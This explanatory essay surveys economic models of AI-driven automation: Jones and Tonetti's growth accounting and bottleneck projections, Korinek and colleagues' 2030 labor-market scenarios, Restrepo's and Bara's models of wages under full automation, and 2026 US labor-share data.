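No official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that gathers and summarizes sources. They had it list at least 100 essential tasks per sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimate how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals.

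By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Korinek and Suh's calibration starts from 61 percent. By ChatGPT's figures, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The rest of the method is growth accounting. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of capital and labor. In private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and Jones and Tonetti split this growth into two parts:

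productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus general improvements such as higher-quality products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

Labor-augmenting productivity, the term that multiplies labor in the production function, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises it by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, a takeover rate of 1.7 percent adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. Automation therefore accounts for all of that growth, leaving a baseline of about zero. The machines' lead then has to account for the whole 1.2 percent. Since capital received 35 percent of income, the lead is about 3.6 percentage points a year.

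This is a minimum if machines tend to take over tasks that use more labor than average. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complex math, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because an employer switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

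If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks, the third of all tasks they performed would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvement in tasks that cost almost nothing adds almost nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. Workers would have received nearly all of the country's income, but the country would have been much poorer.

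The 87 percent falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean productivity had declined. The result depends even more on the ChatGPT estimates. If the true automation rate were half as high, the baseline could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 percent, and the method would no longer show that machines had improved much faster than people. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

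### From 2.5 percent growth to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their projections. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. If this process continues as it has in private business, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration.

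In the other calibration, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Economic growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. In slides from May, Jones put growth in the fast case at 13 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version of the paper in November.

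Without the feedback from research, the last human tasks would take a long time to disappear. At 1.7 percent a year, the human-only share would fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in about 2196. At the computer industry's 4.2 percent, it would reach 1 percent in about 2093. The feedback makes the slow calibration's outcome less certain, because by the paper's approximation, growth eventually explodes if the starting automation rate is above about 1.75 percent, barely more than the estimated 1.7.

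Jones and Tonetti project growth and income shares, which together determine wages. In their central case, labor's share of income hardly changes, so wages rise with output. Wages would be about 13 percent above trend by 2060 in the slow calibration and about 2.4 times the trend by 2040 in the fast one. After that, wages depend on the last tasks to be automated.

| What happens to the last human tasks | Labor's eventual share of income | Eventual wage growth |
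|---|---|---|
| People keep some of them forever | 100% | As fast as people's own productivity |
| They dwindle but never run out | About 63% | As fast as output |
| Machines take over all of them | 0% | As fast as people's own productivity |

Wages follow people's own productivity in both the first and last rows, even though workers receive all the income in one case and almost none in the other. If some tasks stay human, machines become so plentiful that only people limit output. If machines can do everything, a worker earns what it would cost to have machines do the same work. As machines improve, each one earns more, but it takes proportionally fewer of them to replace a worker, so the two effects cancel out. Growth in people's own productivity starts at 0.5 percent a year and speeds up with the flow of ideas, which is much faster under full automation.

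Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but not in this one, because here a machine takes over a task only once it is as cheap as the worker.

We can't tell from history which of the three outcomes to expect, so Jones and Tonetti model all of them. In their slow calibration, the growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Their examples of work that people may still do for at least several decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

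### Is the past a good guide?

Jones argues that change will be gradual, as it was with earlier technologies. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless cars. The measured rate of automation in private business fell slightly after 2000, despite the internet.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines equally at every task, although high pay for bottleneck work gives companies a reason to aim their research there. AI in the model can speed up AI research only by making the whole economy richer, and nobody can build digital workers to make up for the slow growth of human labor. The data also cover little of recent AI, since they end in 2023 for private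 business and in 2017 for most individual industries.

The first three omissions make projected growth too slow, and fixing them would probably shorten the projected bottleneck. The essay also suggests that workers could benefit if people and machines did bottleneck tasks together, because better machines would then make people more productive at them.

The complaint about speed has some theoretical support. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

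Other economists expect slower growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are improving extremely fast but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent, a range between the two calibrations, is more reasonable. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. He therefore doubts that AI will match even the boom around 2000, when output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year.

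### Electricians and office workers in 2030

In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers can switch tasks freely, which is unrealistic over a few years because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek, Jones and three co-authors wrote for Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, therefore divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers have management, professional, sales or office jobs. Everyone else, from construction workers to waiters and home care aides, does work that AI doesn't directly affect. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026.

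In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15 percent a year. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while all other wages are 34 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent.

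The 34 percent is a bottleneck premium, but workers as a group gain nothing. If AI makes the economy 32 percent larger and workers get 45 percent of it, their total income equals 59 percent of what the economy would produce without AI, compared with the 60 percent they started with. Electricians and waiters gain roughly as much as office workers lose, and capital owners receive the extra output.

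The premium also depends on the assumption that physical and face-to-face work outside the cognitive occupations is exempt from automation. The model includes no advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. A capable household robot would push down the wages that rise most in the model.

Even without robots, the wage gap between the two groups would shrink as office workers retrained. In the long run, everyone in the model earns the same wage, and AI typically raises it because people can always build more capital. The projected fall in labor's share may be too steep, since the model leaves out machines getting better at tasks they already did before 2024. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, those improvements shift income toward workers.

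The paper's other scenarios are much milder. By 2030, AI raises output by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario and by about 8 percent in the substantial one, which also has 4 percent fewer people in cognitive jobs. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios. In its survey of 10,980 US adults, median expectations were close to the substantial scenario.

### US pay in 2026

US data can't yet show which scenario is right, because the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that labor's share of income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Anthropic's model measures the share differently, so its 60 percent figure is not comparable. Pay rose by 2.6 percent, but after inflation it was flat or slightly down.

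The record low labor share and stagnant pay may have causes other than the start of the extreme scenario. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the divergence largely predate the AI boom. They came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Higher oil prices also lowered real pay by driving up inflation in the spring and summer.

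A better test would compare pay in cognitive jobs with pay in other jobs. Anthropic's paper describes AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted, and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also finds the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

### When computing power can do everything

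Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if computers can do all human work and computing power keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy that the machines need. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** has to expand for output to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are likely examples.
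- **Supplementary work** can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Examples might be crafts, hospitality and literature.

Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work because its price rises until automating it is worthwhile, as in Trammell and Korinek's threshold model. Some people might stay in bottleneck jobs, but their work would add to what computers produce.

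Wages then depend on how much computing power a person saves. Suppose an hour of someone's work would take 100 units of computing power to reproduce, and each unit can produce 30 cents' worth of goods elsewhere. The hour is worth $30. More computers raise total output, but the hour still saves 100 units, so the wage stays at $30.

People can keep doing supplementary work, but it pays less than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, because employers would automate it if it paid more. Restrepo expects this limit on pay to apply even to jobs that depend on a human touch, such as therapy, because a tireless AI therapist with perfect knowledge of the patient could make up for not being human.

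Labor's share of income approaches zero because computing power keeps growing while the human contribution doesn't. If the workforce is worth 1 million units of computing power and computers supply another 9 million, workers receive 10 percent of income. If computers supply 99 million, workers receive 1 percent, though their pay is the same.

### Would average pay be higher or lower than before?

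Restrepo proves that total wages end up no lower than they were before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to, they would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy, this move can't raise total output, so these workers must already produce and earn at least as much outside the zone.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, people in the zone have to compete for it with the AI economy. Restrepo shows that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, but this doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

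The proof also starts from an economy with no computing power. Today's workers already benefit from machines, and they can lose those gains. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, a worker earns about 1.4 today and 0.5 after full automation, the same as a worker would earn with no machines. Average pay can therefore end up higher than it would be without machines but still far below today's. How far below is uncertain because Trammell and Korinek object to that calibration.

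Pay can also fall during the transition. If computing power is what limits automation, total wages rise smoothly as computing power grows. If computing power is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate certain work, the people who do that work can earn a large premium. They lose it suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that requires their skills.

Wages can start growing again if computers also do research. Suppose computing power grows by 30 percent a year, and each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times harder. In Restrepo's model, wages would then grow by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Labor's share of income would still go to zero, even with wages growing this fast.

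### If some physical work can't be automated

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that labor's share of income stays positive if machines can never do some essential physical task. It can also stay positive if computing power eventually stops growing, because people will keep doing any task that requires more computing power than will ever be available.

Even if physical work takes far more computing power to automate than cognitive work, it can still be automated eventually if computing power keeps growing. In Bara's numerical example, reproducing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years, which halves labor's share, and physical work after 92 years, which reduces it to zero. If computing power doubled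 every year, the gap between the two would be only 23 years instead of about 80.

The example has only about 500,000 full-time workers. With 500 million, both dates would come about 35 years later at the original growth rate. The example also assumes that physical automation requires only computing power, although it would require building robots too.

In Bara's main result, if the physical task can't be automated, labor's share of income settles at a constant level because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work to 1. Pay then keeps rising as computing power grows. With an elasticity below 1, as in most of the bottleneck models, labor's share would approach 100 percent, but output would approach a ceiling and pay would eventually stop rising unless people became more productive.
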